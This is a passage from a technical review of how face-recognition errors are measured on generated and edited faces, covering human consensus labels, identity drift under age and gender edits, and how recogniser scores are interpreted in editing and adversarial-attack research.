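2. **Prototypes.** They moved each seed along the race and gender directions to make six faces: a man and a woman who looked White, Black and East Asian. The 600 prototypes are the intended identities.
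3. **Edits.** Each prototype received four changes of pose (15 and 30 degrees to either side), four of lighting (from above, below, left and right), four of age and four of expression. With the prototype itself, that makes 17 images.
4. **Clean-up.** They painted everything outside the head white.
5. **Pairs.** They compared each prototype with its own edited versions, which gave 12,000 intended same-person pairs. They also compared it with the images of three other prototypes of the same race and gender, which gave 36,000 intended different-person pairs.
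6. **Questions.** Nine annotators judged each pair as "likely same", "possibly same", "not sure", "possibly different" or "likely different". In all, 1,905 people gave 432,000 answers.

Choosing seeds with very different face shapes removes near-duplicates, but it also removes most of the lookalikes. So the false match rates from this dataset are probably lower than they would be for randomly chosen strangers of the same race and gender.

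The number of same-person pairs is also puzzling, because 16 edits of each of 600 prototypes make 9,600 pairs, not 12,000. The paper does not explain the difference. The unedited prototype probably counts as one of five images in each of the four series, which gives 20 pairs per prototype, four of which compare the prototype with itself. If so, a fifth of the same-person pairs are two copies of one image, which no recogniser would reject. A recogniser that missed 10% of the edited pairs would then appear to miss only 8%.

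### Turning nine answers into a label

Liang and colleagues convert the answers to numbers from 0 ("likely same") to 1 ("likely different") in steps of 0.25. They discard the two lowest and two highest of the nine and call the average of the other five the Human Consensus Identity Confidence (HCIC), although a higher value means people were more inclined to see two different people. A pair counts as the same person if its HCIC is at most 0.3, and as different people otherwise. They use this label instead of the intended one to calculate false match and false non-match rates.

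Suppose nine annotators compare a prototype with an older version of the same face and answer as follows.

| Answer | Value | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Likely same | 0 | 3 |
| Possibly same | 0.25 | 2 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 1 |
| Possibly different | 0.75 | 2 |
| Likely different | 1 | 1 |

Dropping the two lowest and two highest values leaves 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which average 0.35. The pair is therefore labelled "different people", even though five annotators leaned towards "same" and only three towards "different". If the unsure annotator had answered "possibly same", the average would be 0.30 and the label would be "same person". A recogniser that matches the two faces is counted as making a false match under the first label and as correct under the second.

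Discarding the extremes protects the label from one or two careless annotators. But there is no category for pairs that people could not decide on, so these pairs nearly always count as two different people. For example, if all nine annotators answer "not sure", the HCIC is 0.5, which counts as different people.

Counting undecided pairs as different people matters because false match rates are usually very small. Suppose annotators were undecided about 1,000 of the intended same-person pairs and a recogniser matched 900 of them. Those 900 would count as false matches even if the recogniser were right about every one. Among roughly 36,000 different-person pairs, they alone would produce a false match rate of about 2.5%. Tramèr and colleagues, who also used several labellers per picture, counted digits without an agreed label separately. The undecided face pairs could have been counted separately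 too.

Liang and colleagues repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.4 and found basically the same trends. This is reassuring about which groups have higher error rates, but less so about the rates themselves, because both cut-offs are also below 0.5, so "not sure" still counts as "different".

They removed only pairs in which annotators had rated a face as very artificial, which left 11,682 same-person and 35,406 different-person pairs. The removed faces included men with hairstyles typical of women and heads with badly cut-out hair.

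### How often annotators saw a different person

Liang and colleagues report that annotators generally agreed with the intended identities but disagreed on "a significant number" of images. They give no percentage, and the paper and its supplement plot the answers as histograms for each attribute, without a rate for each size of edit. The supplement also shows examples in which annotators saw two people where the generator should have drawn one. Liang and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across attributes, which suggests that age edits did not differ greatly from pose and lighting edits, but the description is too vague to rule out a moderate difference.

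Such a difference would be informative because the edits work in different ways. EG3D changes the pose by rendering the face from another viewpoint, and a separate network changes the lighting of the finished picture, so neither edit moves the latent code. Age and expression edits move it along a direction fitted to the scores of other models, which can change other attributes too. If annotators answer "different" after a 30-degree turn of the head, the most likely reason is that people find turned heads hard to compare. If they answer "different" for an aged face, the edited image may actually show someone else. Liang and colleagues acknowledge both synthesis errors and natural variation in human perception as explanations, but they do not separate them.

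The pose pairs could serve as a rough control. If, to use invented figures, annotators rejected 10% of pairs with large pose changes and 25% of pairs with large age changes, some of the extra 15 points would probably be identity drift. The real rates could be calculated from the images and annotations, which can be downloaded under the name CausalFace from the project page for *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*.

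Annotators also disagreed with one another. The median standard deviation of the answers was about 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, which Liang and colleagues call good consistency. Nine people choosing among the five answers at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so agreement on a typical pair was not strong. The average of nine answers is much steadier than a single answer, with a standard error of about 0.1, but a pair with an HCIC of 0.25 or 0.35 could still easily receive the opposite label from nine other people.

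In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024), Hausladen, Knott and colleagues later used the dataset to study how CLIP, the model that compares pictures with text, responds to faces. They write that the nine annotations were collected to ensure that a face's apparent identity was not changing. But the annotations only record where people saw a change, and Liang and colleagues relabelled those pairs rather than removing them. Hausladen's team used 18,000 images, but the published identity answers cover only 10,200. Unless further answers exist, at least 7,800 of the images had no identity check.

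### What the edits did to the recognisers

The three recognisers were a SphereFace model trained on VGGFace2 and two ArcFace models, one trained on MS1MV3 and the other on Glint360k. Liang and colleagues compared identity scores for every attribute and found them highest for two images of one prototype, lower for two prototypes of the same race and gender, and lowest for faces from different demographic groups. They conclude that the models rely heavily on race and gender, and that telling people apart is much harder within a group than between groups.

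Scores also fell as the head turned away from the camera. Overall, pose and expression affected the recognisers more than age and lighting did. Pérez and colleagues got slightly different results, finding ArcFace more sensitive to age than to smiling. The two studies chose the sizes of their edits differently. Here the expressions ranged from a frown to a broad smile, and there is no common unit for comparing the size of a smile edit with that of a ten-year age edit.

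The score comparison also groups the pairs by intended identity rather than by the annotators' answers, so a lower score after an age edit may not be the recogniser's error. Plotting the identity score against the HCIC for each attribute would show whether the same edits affected the recognisers and the annotators.

Liang and colleagues use the annotators' labels to calculate the error rates, which they plot as curves over all match thresholds. They describe the differences between groups in words.

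| Edit | Differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Pose | All three recognisers differ by race; ArcFace (Glint360k) does much worse on Black women |
| Lighting | Fairly similar across groups, but ArcFace (MS1MV3) does worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Expression | All three do best on White men |
| Age | All three do worst on Black men; SphereFace does clearly better on White faces |

All three recognisers made the fewest errors on White faces overall, while differences between men and women were less consistent. Error rates differed between groups at the same threshold, so an operator who sets one threshold for everybody serves some groups worse than others.

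Two features of the method, the generator and label noise, could produce part of this pattern. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that StyleGAN2 tended to generate Caucasian-looking faces because its training photographs are skewed that way. If EG3D has a similar skew, its age edits may distort Black faces more, and some of the recognisers' extra errors on Black men would come from worse pictures. Label noise could also make a recogniser seem biased. If annotators mislabelled 5% of pairs in one group and 10% in another, a recogniser that was always right would have measured error rates of 5% and 10%. Liang and colleagues partly address both concerns, since they found no statistical difference between groups in how annotators judged the pairs.

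### How well people match strangers

People easily recognise friends in poor pictures, but find it much harder to judge whether two photographs show the same stranger. The annotators had never seen any of these faces before, so they had the harder task.

Uittenhove, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic and natural face identity processing share common mechanisms*, describe judging whether two faces are the same person as extremely error-prone, even for trained professionals. They tested 90 people on real faces and on faces from EG3D, the generator that Liang and colleagues used. In each trial, participants saw two faces one after the other, for half a second each.

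| Pairs | Real faces, correct | EG3D faces, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 92.7% | 78.1% |
| Different people | 89.0% | 81.8% |

The gap does not show that generated faces are inherently harder to match. The real same-person pairs were versions of one photograph with altered contrast, brightness, size or rotation, while the generated pairs came from slightly different latent codes and could differ in expression. Uittenhove and colleagues also labelled generated images as the same person when their ArcFace score exceeded a threshold, so some of the 22% of "wrong" answers may be people correctly noticing identity drift that ArcFace missed. Liang and colleagues instead treated human judgements as the correct answers when testing recognisers.

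Liang and colleagues' annotators had better viewing conditions because they saw both faces together. But the study also used a wider range of edits, and Uittenhove and colleagues leave open whether people perceive aged or turned versions of a generated face the same way they perceive aged or turned versions of a real one.

Research on real photographs suggests that faces are especially hard to match across an age gap. *Understanding face matching* reports that people do better on a test in which the two pictures of a person were taken minutes apart than on one in which they were taken several months apart. In *Unfamiliar face matching with photographs of infants and children*, participants were right about 72.0% of pairs when both photographs showed infants, but only 64.4% when one showed an infant and the other a child, compared with 50% for guessing. Adults are probably easier to match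 because children's faces change unusually fast, but the age edits in this dataset also cover a wide range, and annotators rated the results from "child" to "senior".

Combining nine answers helps less than one might expect. Suppose each annotator answers only "likely same" or "likely different", recognises a genuine same-person pair 64% of the time, as in the infant-and-child experiment, and makes errors independently of the others. A simple majority of nine would then label same-person pairs correctly about 81% of the time. The cut-off of 0.3 is stricter, requiring at least six "same" answers, which same-person pairs would receive only 58% of the time. For different-person pairs, with the 35% false alarm rate from the same experiment, the label would be right about 95% of the time. The rule would therefore mostly err by labelling one person as two. Real errors are also not independent,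 since annotators tend to make mistakes on the same pairs.

Observers also differ a great deal. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that "super-recognisers", who have exceptional ability, beat ordinary participants on a series of face tests. Dunn Lab's *Tools & Demos*, a page from a research group that builds such tests, adds that people can feel certain when they are wrong. Confidence affects the score because "likely same" and "possibly same" are a quarter of the scale apart. A cautious annotator may answer "possibly different" where a bold one who saw the same thing answers "likely different". Liang and colleagues report no test of their annotators' ability, although a short standard test would have let them give better observers more weight.

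### Hair, background and who the annotators are

Removing the background was meant to eliminate stray artefacts in some pictures, such as fingers beside the face, and to keep the background from influencing the annotators. Two images from one prototype can share a background or clothing, which annotators could have used to answer "same" without studying the face. Without these cues, the answers depend more on the head, which is what the recognisers are meant to compare.

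Liang and colleagues warn that faces generated from one starting point can have nearly identical hairstyles, and that annotators, who could see the hair, may have relied on it. This bias would hide identity drift, because people could judge two faces to be the same person even though the features had changed.

They also removed the hair with a segmentation model and obtained similar trends. That passage is about whether recognisers can ignore hair and doesn't mention a second round of human answers, so it gives little evidence about whether the annotators relied on hair. Repeating the human task without hair would be a useful check, but it would measure something slightly different, because people normally use hair to recognise each other and a bald, cropped face is harder to match. If annotators then answered "different" more often, hair might have been concealing identity drift, or the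 task might simply have become harder.

The annotators' own backgrounds may also matter, because people are usually better at identifying members of their own demographic group. Liang and colleagues say they could not ensure that their annotators came from different regions of the world, but Hausladen and colleagues describe the annotators as recruited worldwide and therefore diverse. The similar answers across groups are some evidence against a strong effect, but they are averaged over all annotators. Splitting the answers by the annotators' own group would test this more directly.

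### Identity without a real person

These pictures don't show real people, so there is no true identity to check answers against. Balakrishnan and colleagues faced the same problem with gender and age, and argued that observers' perceptions are enough. People call the Venus de Milo female even though it is marble. A system that estimates gender from a picture is in effect predicting what a casual observer would say, so observers' reports are a suitable standard for it.

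The argument is harder to apply to identity. Whether two real photographs show the same person is a fact about the world, and appearance is only evidence for it. Identical twins can be mistaken for one person, and a man photographed at twenty and again at seventy may look like two. Face recognition at a border has to establish the fact, so a recogniser that matches the man's two photographs is correct even if nine strangers say they show different people. Generated faces have no identity beyond their appearance, so a recogniser that matched two of them despite the same disagreement would be wrong.

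Human consensus is therefore a good standard for whether two faces look like the same person, but an uncertain one for whether they are the same person, which is what face recognition is used to determine. It suits edits to pose and lighting, which rarely mislead careful observers about who a real person is, much better than edits to age, because real ageing can make someone unrecognisable to strangers. A recogniser trained on photographs of people taken decades apart might judge aged faces better than the annotators, but its correct answers would be scored as errors wherever they differed from the annotators' labels.

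Liang and colleagues suggest also showing annotators pairs of real photographs and comparing their answers with those for the generated pairs. Because the identities in real photographs are known, the experiment would show how often nine strangers reject a true match after a given number of years. If they rejected 20% of true matches taken thirty years apart and 35% of generated pairs with a similar apparent gap, the difference would be a first estimate of how often the generator had produced a different person.

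## Testing face recognition after age, gender and other edits

Liang and colleagues asked people which edited faces still showed the same person. Most tests of recognisers on edited faces skip that step and only count how many pictures still match. Banerjee, Mullangi and colleagues (2024) ran a broad test of this kind in *Mitigating the Impact of Attribute Editing on Face Recognition*. They requested edits to 26 attributes for 300 people, 100 each from CelebA, LFW and CelebAMaskHQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity photographs with outlines of the hair, nose and other parts. Fifteen of the attributes concern hair, facial features and accessories, four concern age and sex, and seven are expressions. They used two recognisers to match the edited faces, ArcFace and AdaFace, whose training takes image quality into account.

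### Drawing a new picture or repainting part of one

Banerjee and colleagues used DreamBooth for what they call global editing. DreamBooth fine-tunes the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, here on ten photographs of one person, until a rare word in the prompt stands for that person. They then prompted the model for, say, a photo of that person with black hair. DreamBooth generates a new image from what it has learned instead of editing an existing photograph, so the pose, the lighting and the whole face can differ from any real picture.

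Their local method, CN-IP, starts from a single photograph and a mask marking the region to change, such as the hair. At each denoising step, it restores the original content outside the mask, much as ImageNet-E did with its animals. A depth map of the face helps the new region fit its surroundings. They compared CN-IP with two editors that need no training on the individual, InstantID and BLIP-Diffusion. BLIP-Diffusion also takes a reference picture that shows the attribute.

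### Match rates before and after

The table gives false non-match rates for DreamBooth pictures of people in LFW. The stricter threshold allows 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons and the looser one allows 1 in 1,000. The last column shows the rates after the remedy Banerjee and colleagues propose for global editing.

| Prompt | ArcFace, strict | ArcFace, looser | AdaFace, strict | ArcFace, strict, with remedy |
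|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 10% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No attribute | 24% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| Black hair | 87% | 6% | 16% | 19% |
| Male | 83% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| Moustache | 71% | 8% | 11% | 21% |
| Anger | 60% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| Female | 59% | 27% | 25% | 18% |
| Old | 43% | 16% | 17% | 13% |
| Eyeglasses | 42% | 12% | 6% | 25% |
| Happy | 16% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| Fringe | 14% | 3% | 5% | 17% |
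| Big lips | 14% | 2% | 5% | 30% |

Banerjee and colleagues report that six edits harmed matching on both CelebA and LFW with both recognisers: black hair, baldness, male, female, old and anger. Failure rates varied less on CelebA, where ArcFace at the strict threshold failed to match 33% of the real photographs, 62% of the angry faces and 28% of the happy ones. The happy faces may have matched better than the real photographs because DreamBooth tends to draw clear, well-lit portraits.

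The highest rejection rate depends heavily on the threshold. ArcFace rejected 87% of the black-haired faces at the strict setting but only 6% at the looser one, so most of their scores must lie between the two thresholds. More than a quarter of the faces edited to look female still failed at the looser setting, so they are further from the originals than the black-haired faces are.

On CelebAMaskHQ, BLIP-Diffusion did far worse than the other editors. At the strict threshold, ArcFace rejected between 78% and 96% of its pictures, compared with 15% of the real photographs. The results table lists the 96% for hats, but the text lists it for a slightly open mouth. ArcFace rejected 21% to 27% of InstantID's pictures, but InstantID mostly returned the original with slight variations, and it could not process 30% of the photographs because it found no face.

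### What the non-matches could mean

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that attribute editing can be used to evade face recognition. This conclusion holds only if the generator preserved the person's identity, which non-match rates alone can't show.

Their "no attribute" prompt is a useful control because it makes DreamBooth redraw the person without any requested change. On LFW, this alone raised ArcFace's non-match rate from 10% to 24%. The 42% rate for eyeglasses is therefore 18 points above the control and 32 points above the real photographs. Prompts for a fringe, big lips or a happy face gave lower rates than the control, so they show no harm from the attribute itself. Banerjee and colleagues report this control for CelebA and LFW but not for CelebAMaskHQ, where they tested the local method.

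The control doesn't explain the remaining 18 points. Asking for glasses may lead the generator to alter the eyes and the age of the face, or ArcFace may handle glasses badly. If ArcFace matched real photographs of the same people with and without glasses but rejected the generated ones, the generator would be the likely cause. Human judges could also have compared the faces, but the study includes neither check. It replaces the usual user study with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, but asks it only whether the requested attribute is present.

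The remedies provide indirect evidence about whether the generator or the recogniser caused the non-matches, because they change only the generator. With the global remedy, ArcFace's non-match rate for "male" fell from 83% to 10%, the same as for real photographs. If ArcFace had been failing to match male-looking versions of the same face, it would still have rejected them. So either the original DreamBooth was generating different people, or the remedied version was no longer making the edit.

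### The two remedies and their gains

The global remedy, DB-prop, adds 780 captioned example pictures to DreamBooth, 30 for each attribute, to show the model what "bald" or "old" looks like on other people. It also adds a contrastive term to the training objective, which pulls the latent code of each denoised picture towards that of the clean photograph.

On LFW the remedy lowered ArcFace's average non-match rate over the 26 attributes from about 40% to about 24% at the strict threshold. On CelebA the average stayed at about 39%. Banerjee and colleagues' table shows the rate on CelebA rising for more than half of the attributes, including from 30% to 50% for eyeglasses, although they write that the remedy reduced it in all cases. AdaFace's average on CelebA fell from about 10% to under 9%.

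Some of the gain may come from edits that did not happen, since a face that was supposed to be aged but wasn't is easy to match. When DB-prop was meant to produce an old person for CelebAMaskHQ, LLaVA classified only 25% of the pictures as showing one. The rate was 35% for "male" and 41% for black hair. These rates are rough, because LLaVA answered only 59% of questions about labelled real photographs correctly. But the remedy helped ArcFace most on LFW for "male" and black hair, two of these three attributes.

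With the local method, Arcface's non-match rate was between 19% and 29% for all eleven attributes tested, only 4 to 14 points above the rate for real photographs, as expected if most of the face keeps its original content. The extra failures may come from passing the photographs through the diffusion model. Reconstructing them without any edit would have measured that effect.

The local method failed when the mask had to cover the whole face. Banerjee and colleagues report that, for changes of expression, the model invented facial details and produced "random faces".

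### Real ageing as the baseline

An aged face should score lower against its source photograph even if the edit is perfect, because real faces change with age. Two different photographs of one person score below 1 even without an edit. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), which transfers a person's face into other pictures, reports ArcFace scores for 240 people. A real photograph scored 0.677 on average against other photographs of the same person, and 0.011 against photographs of somebody else.

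A person's match score falls as the time between photos grows. *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (2019) found this with three recognisers, and also found that older people generally scored lower than younger people after the same number of years. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) found a gradual decline with every algorithm it tested, but the size of the decline varied greatly between them. An age edit therefore needs a baseline from the same recogniser and from people of the same starting age.

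Adults' match scores decline slowly as the time between photographs grows. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) summarises a study of police mugshots by Best-Rowden and colleagues, in which the average score for pairs taken up to 15 years apart was still above the threshold for a false match rate of 0.01%. This result isn't directly comparable with GANalyzer's, where only 64% of faces still matched after an edit that added about 12 years. Many individual pairs can fall below the threshold even when the average is above it, and the two results come from different recognisers, so the gap between them doesn't prove that GANalyzer's faces drifted.

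Children's faces change much faster than adults'. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017) estimated that 99% of children would stay above the match threshold for only 2 to 2.5 years, depending on the recogniser. *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024) followed children for up to eight years and found that match rates declined, particularly after the fourth year. If a generator turns a ten-year-old into an adult and the recogniser rejects the result, it might well have rejected a genuine photograph of the same person as an adult.

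Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DiverAge*, turned this idea into a measurement. They sorted real photographs into eight age groups, from 0–5 to 71 and over, and averaged the identity scores of same-person pairs for every combination of groups. They then rescaled the averages so that pairs within one age group count as 1. This makes the real pairs easier to compare with generated faces, which share the pose and lighting of one source photograph. The rescaled value for groups i and j is Z[i, j], and Ŝ[i, j] is the score between two generated faces of those ages. The drift error over A age groups is

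1/(A(A − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} max(0, Z[i, j] − Ŝ[i, j])

Suppose real pairs from two distant age groups have a value of 0.60. If the generated faces score 0.45, they add 0.15 to the sum. If they score 0.70, they add nothing, because they have drifted no further than real people do. The measure uses a recogniser's scores for both the real and the generated faces, so that recogniser's weaknesses affect the result.

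If a test compares an aged face only with its source, a generator can score well by hardly ageing the face. In tests of six methods by Zou and colleagues, AgeTransGAN had the highest identity score (0.583) but also the largest error in the age it produced, 6.7 years. CUSP had the smallest age error, 2.9 years, and the lowest identity score, 0.337. Some of CUSP's lower identity score is expected from successful ageing, and the rest may be identity drift.

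The choice of editor can matter more than how well the recogniser matches faces across ages. *Face Time Traveller* (2026) compared three editors using the same photographs and matching procedure, with a false match rate of 0.01%. When the target age was 60, the recogniser rejected 13% of faces from the paper's own editor, 33% from FADING and 45% from CUSP. The target age was the same for all three, so the recogniser's performance on sixty-year-olds can't explain the gap, though an editor that aged people less would also do better. When the target age was two, the recogniser rejected between 52% and 60% of faces from every editor, which is unsurprising because real children quickly become hard to match.

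Subtracting the baseline, the rejection rate for real photographs with the same age gap, gives a first estimate of how much of an age effect comes from the generator. If a recogniser rejects 20% of genuine pairs taken 30 years apart and 50% of pairs in which the generator aged the face by 30 years, the 20% are real errors, because those photographs show the same person. The other 30 points need a separate explanation, and identity drift is the first to check. *Synthetic Face Ageing* (2024) tested ArcFace on both real and synthetic age gaps, a comparison that studies of age edits usually lack.

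### Can identity survive a change of gender?

The correct identity label is easy to define after an age edit, because people remain the same person as they age, but it is much less clear after a gender edit.

Yang, Hossain and colleagues (2020) treat identity as a summary of a face's attributes in *S2FGAN*, a system that turns sketches into editable faces. They remark that preserving identity through an edit that replaces a defining attribute "could be a paradox", because on this view the edit also replaces the identity. For example, changing a woman's face into a man's loses the original's feminine identity. Under this definition, as under that of Nickabadi and colleagues, a recogniser is always right to reject the edited face.

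Yang and colleagues avoid the paradox by defining identity differently. Let r be a face's latent code and M(r, a) the code after a change of a in its attributes. They assume that the edit preserves identity if and only if it can be undone and has the requested effect. Being undone means that

M(M(r, a), −a) = r

and having the requested effect means that each attribute's score moves by exactly the amount requested.

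This condition is too easy to meet, because a reversible edit only has to keep the information needed to rebuild the original, and the edited face can still look like a different person. For example, if the code is (1, 2) and the gender direction is (1, 0), a step of 5 gives (6, 2) and a step of −5 returns to (1, 2). A step of 500 can be undone just as well, whatever face it produces. GANalyzer's strongest male edit was also a step along a fixed line, so it would meet the condition if the rest of its method were exact, yet only 42% of those faces still matched.

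The result of a gender edit can also be treated as a hypothetical sibling, but then a face recogniser should output "no match" when comparing it with the original. An edited picture of a woman would show the brother she might have had, with the family's eyes and chin. A brother is a different person, and a passport gate that let him through on his sister's passport would have made a false match. Showing a sibling is still a reasonable aim for a photo app, and the resemblance explains why people can find such an edit faithful.

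People remain the same person when they transition, so gendered appearance can change without a change of identity. Photographs of the same people before and after transition could provide a baseline for gender like the one for age. A generator's "male" edit differs from transition because it moves a face towards the faces of other men and may change bone structure that would stay the same in a real person.

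Researchers have scored the same outcome in opposite ways, and at most one can be right for a given picture. After changing a face's gender, Tang and colleagues, who introduced Type I attacks, counted it as an error when FaceNet still output "match", while Banerjee and colleagues counted "no match" as the error. The figures for "male" and "female" are also hard to interpret because Banerjee and colleagues don't separate out people who already had the requested gender.

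I would leave gender edits out of a recogniser's headline error rate and report them separately. If a study does count them, it should include only faces that people have judged to still show the original person, which probably limits it to small edits.

### Identity drift in current editors

Most people now edit photographs by giving written instructions to a general-purpose image model. These models produce much more realistic images than the generators of 2019, but they still change faces. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) measured this in September on about 300 people in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*. They averaged the ArcFace embeddings of several photographs of each person and scored every output against that average. On editing tasks, the mean score was 0.68 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 0.62 for Google's Nano Banana 2. The models often followed the instruction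 well but altered subtle features, producing a plausible face that looked like somebody else.

Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells a layer that stores a person's identity and supplies it to such models. Adding this layer raised the two scores to 0.79 and 0.76. They don't report how an unedited photograph would score, so we can't tell how much of the gap between these scores and 1 comes from identity drift.

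They also ran a human test that avoids the difficulty of matching strangers. Ten people agreed to have pictures made of themselves, and only they or people who knew them compared the results. In about 1,000 comparisons, raters preferred the versions with Phota's layer. But they judged instruction-following, quality and likeness together, so the result doesn't isolate identity.

In *PRIVATEEDIT*, Tamboli, Punyamoorty and colleagues (2026) sent 100 front-facing CelebA photographs to OpenAI's image service, with and without the face hidden, and asked for professional headshots. The average identity score against the original was 0.389 when they sent the whole photograph. When they hid the face, the service generated a new one and the score fell to 0.123. Pasting the original face back into the generated picture raised the score to 0.766.

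The gain from 0.389 to 0.766 therefore comes from the pasting. Masking protects the person's privacy but, by itself, makes the likeness worse. Tamboli and colleagues attribute the unmasked version's low score to the service making faces more symmetrical or "professional". Yet ten raters gave that version 4.72 out of 5 for preserving identity, compared with 4.96 for the pasted one. Either the raters were lenient or the recogniser was very sensitive to changes that people overlook.

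Pasting the original face back works for a headshot because the request concerns the clothes, lighting and background, but it would undo an age edit. Banerjee and colleagues' local method has the same limit, so it can protect a face during a change of hat but not during an age edit.

### Several edits in a row

People often edit a picture several times, and each edit starts from the previous result. Ren and colleagues measured identity after successive instructions to make edits such as turning the head, changing the lighting and adding sunglasses.

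| Editor | Score at the start | Score after four edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| GPT-Image-2 with Phota's layer | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Nano Banana 2 with Phota's layer | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, ran a much larger test that did not promote a product. They applied sequences of four edits with six editors and evaluated about a million images. They scored each edited face by its highest similarity to any of several reference photographs of the same celebrity. Across the four steps, the score was on average 22% to 33% lower than at the start for most editors, and more than 80% lower for Flux-Dev.

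The smaller drops look worse than they are because the starting scores were so high. Nair and colleagues selected CelebA photographs that scored above 0.95 against a reference, so the reference was probably a near copy of the same picture. Four of the five editors lowered the CelebA score by 29% to 33%, which leaves about 0.64 to 0.71. That is close to the 0.677 that *MYSTIQUE* found for two genuine photographs of one person, although taking the best of several references should give a higher score than an average. Much of the loss may be the ordinary difference between two photographs of the same person. Flux-Dev's 89% drop leaves about 0.1, which is much closer to the score for two different people.

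Attribute entanglement also occurs in editors that follow text instructions. Nair and colleagues counted an average of about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, but Flux-Dev raised that average with 64 to 68, while the other editors made between 14 and 28. Several editors turned the hair brown when asked for a bob cut, or added a handlebar moustache when asked for mutton chops. The editors made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men, and to older people. A language model counted the changes using a list of eight features, such as hair colour, beard and glasses, so the figures would not include a change to the jaw or nose.

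Identity drifts more over longer sequences of edits. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) describes a ten-edit session in which a chef's appearance began to change at the first edit and had shifted substantially by the tenth. The model used was a version of the paper's own, trained without its identity safeguard, and it still followed the instructions. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) reports that FLUX Kontext, a competing editor, often shows identity drift after a single edit, especially a large one such as adding a beard.

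These tests mostly use edits that should change identity little. Ren and colleagues list no age or gender changes, and Nair and colleagues left out changes to the jaw and nose because those affect identity. Current editors could well cause more identity drift than these tests show when they make a face look older.

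## Using face-recognition scores to check that identity survived

To check whether identity survived an edit, researchers usually compare the original and edited faces with a face-recognition model and report the mean identity score or the share of pairs above a match threshold. Anand, Garg and Mitra (2025), in *IP-FaceDiff*, used this check on a method that edits faces in videos. They trained the method with a penalty based on ArcFace, so they scored its results with three other recognisers, VGGFace, CosFace and FaceNet. With CosFace, the average distance between the original and the edited video (1 minus the identity score) was 0.21, compared with 0.32 for the best competing method.

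They also used each edited video to search a database of 35,000 videos, and the original came first in 96% of searches. A search needs no match threshold, but it is a lenient test because nearly all the other videos show unrelated people. The original can rank first even if the edited face has drifted far from it.

### How the threshold changes the result

Suppose two editing methods each age four faces, and a face-recognition model compares each edited face with its original. A similarity threshold of 0.30 allows 1 false match in 1,000 comparisons, and a threshold of 0.40 allows 1 in 100,000.

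| | Scores | Mean | Pass at 0.30 | Pass at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.33, 0.34, 0.36, 0.37 | 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Method B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.35 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Both methods have a mean score of 0.35, which passes at the looser threshold and fails at the stricter one. But method A preserves every identity at the looser threshold and none at the stricter one, while method B preserves two at both. Method B probably lost two faces completely and kept two well, which the mean does not show.

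Failing the strict threshold is weak evidence that the edited face shows a different person, because some unedited photographs of the same person also fail it.

Published thresholds differ by more than those in this example. Agarwal and Bhrany (2026), in *Envisage*, built a tool that shows patients how their nose might look after surgery. They accepted before-and-after photographs as the same patient if the ArcFace score was at least 0.35, but rejected an edited picture that scored below 0.65 against its source. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.6 in *LAFR*, a method for restoring damaged photographs of faces. An edited face that scored 0.5 would pass only the 0.35 limit. A stricter limit for edited pictures makes sense because they share their source's pose and lighting, but neither paper's main text ties its limits to a false match rate.

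### The same low score in attack and editing research

After a dodging attack, researchers often test the edited face on a second recogniser that was not used in the attack. If the second recogniser's score is low, they report that the attack transferred.

Editing researchers also compare the original face with the edited one, using a recogniser that played no part in the editing. If the score is low, they assume that the recogniser is right and count the edit as a failure because it changed the person's identity. Attack researchers can count the same picture with the same score as a success, because they assume that the generator preserved the identity and the recogniser is wrong.

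Adding more recognisers does not resolve this, because they may all share a weakness. Their scores still do not show whether people see the same person. The table assumes that the attacked model has already output "no match".

| People see | Second recogniser outputs "match" | Second recogniser outputs "no match" |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | The attack worked but did not transfer | The attack worked and transferred |
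| A different person | The attacked model was right and the second recogniser made a false match | Both recognisers were right and there was no attack |

Suppose the attacked model rejects 1,000 edited faces and a second recogniser rejects 400 of them. An attack paper would report a transfer rate of 40%, and an editing paper would report that 60% of identities survived. People then judge all 1,000 and see the original person in 240 of the 400 that the second recogniser rejected and 540 of the 600 it matched.

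The edit therefore preserved 780 identities (78%). Only those 780 faces are valid attacks, and 240 of them (31%) transferred. The attack paper's figure was too high because 160 of its 400 successes showed a different person, and the editing paper's figure was too low because it counted 240 recogniser errors as lost identities.

Some researchers use the second recogniser as a filter and keep only the edited faces that it matches with the original. In this example, the filter would discard the 240 faces that fooled both recognisers, which are the most serious failures, but keep 60 faces that show somebody else. The remaining attacks would exploit only weaknesses that the two models do not share.

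### Impersonation

A successful impersonation is an adversarial example only if people still see the source person in the edited face, rather than the target or a third person.

A face can match two people at once, so a high score against the source does not rule out a real likeness to the target. The embeddings of two strangers are roughly at right angles, so their identity score is close to 0. An embedding halfway between them is 45 degrees from each and scores cos 45° ≈ 0.71 against both. In *MYSTIQUE*'s tests, two genuine photographs of the same person score lower than this on average. People might see such a face as either person or as neither.

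Testing transfer to a second recogniser also does not establish whether the source identity survived. A low score against the target, as in the SemanticAdv experiments at the strict threshold, makes a real likeness to the target less probable, but the face may show either the source person or a third person.

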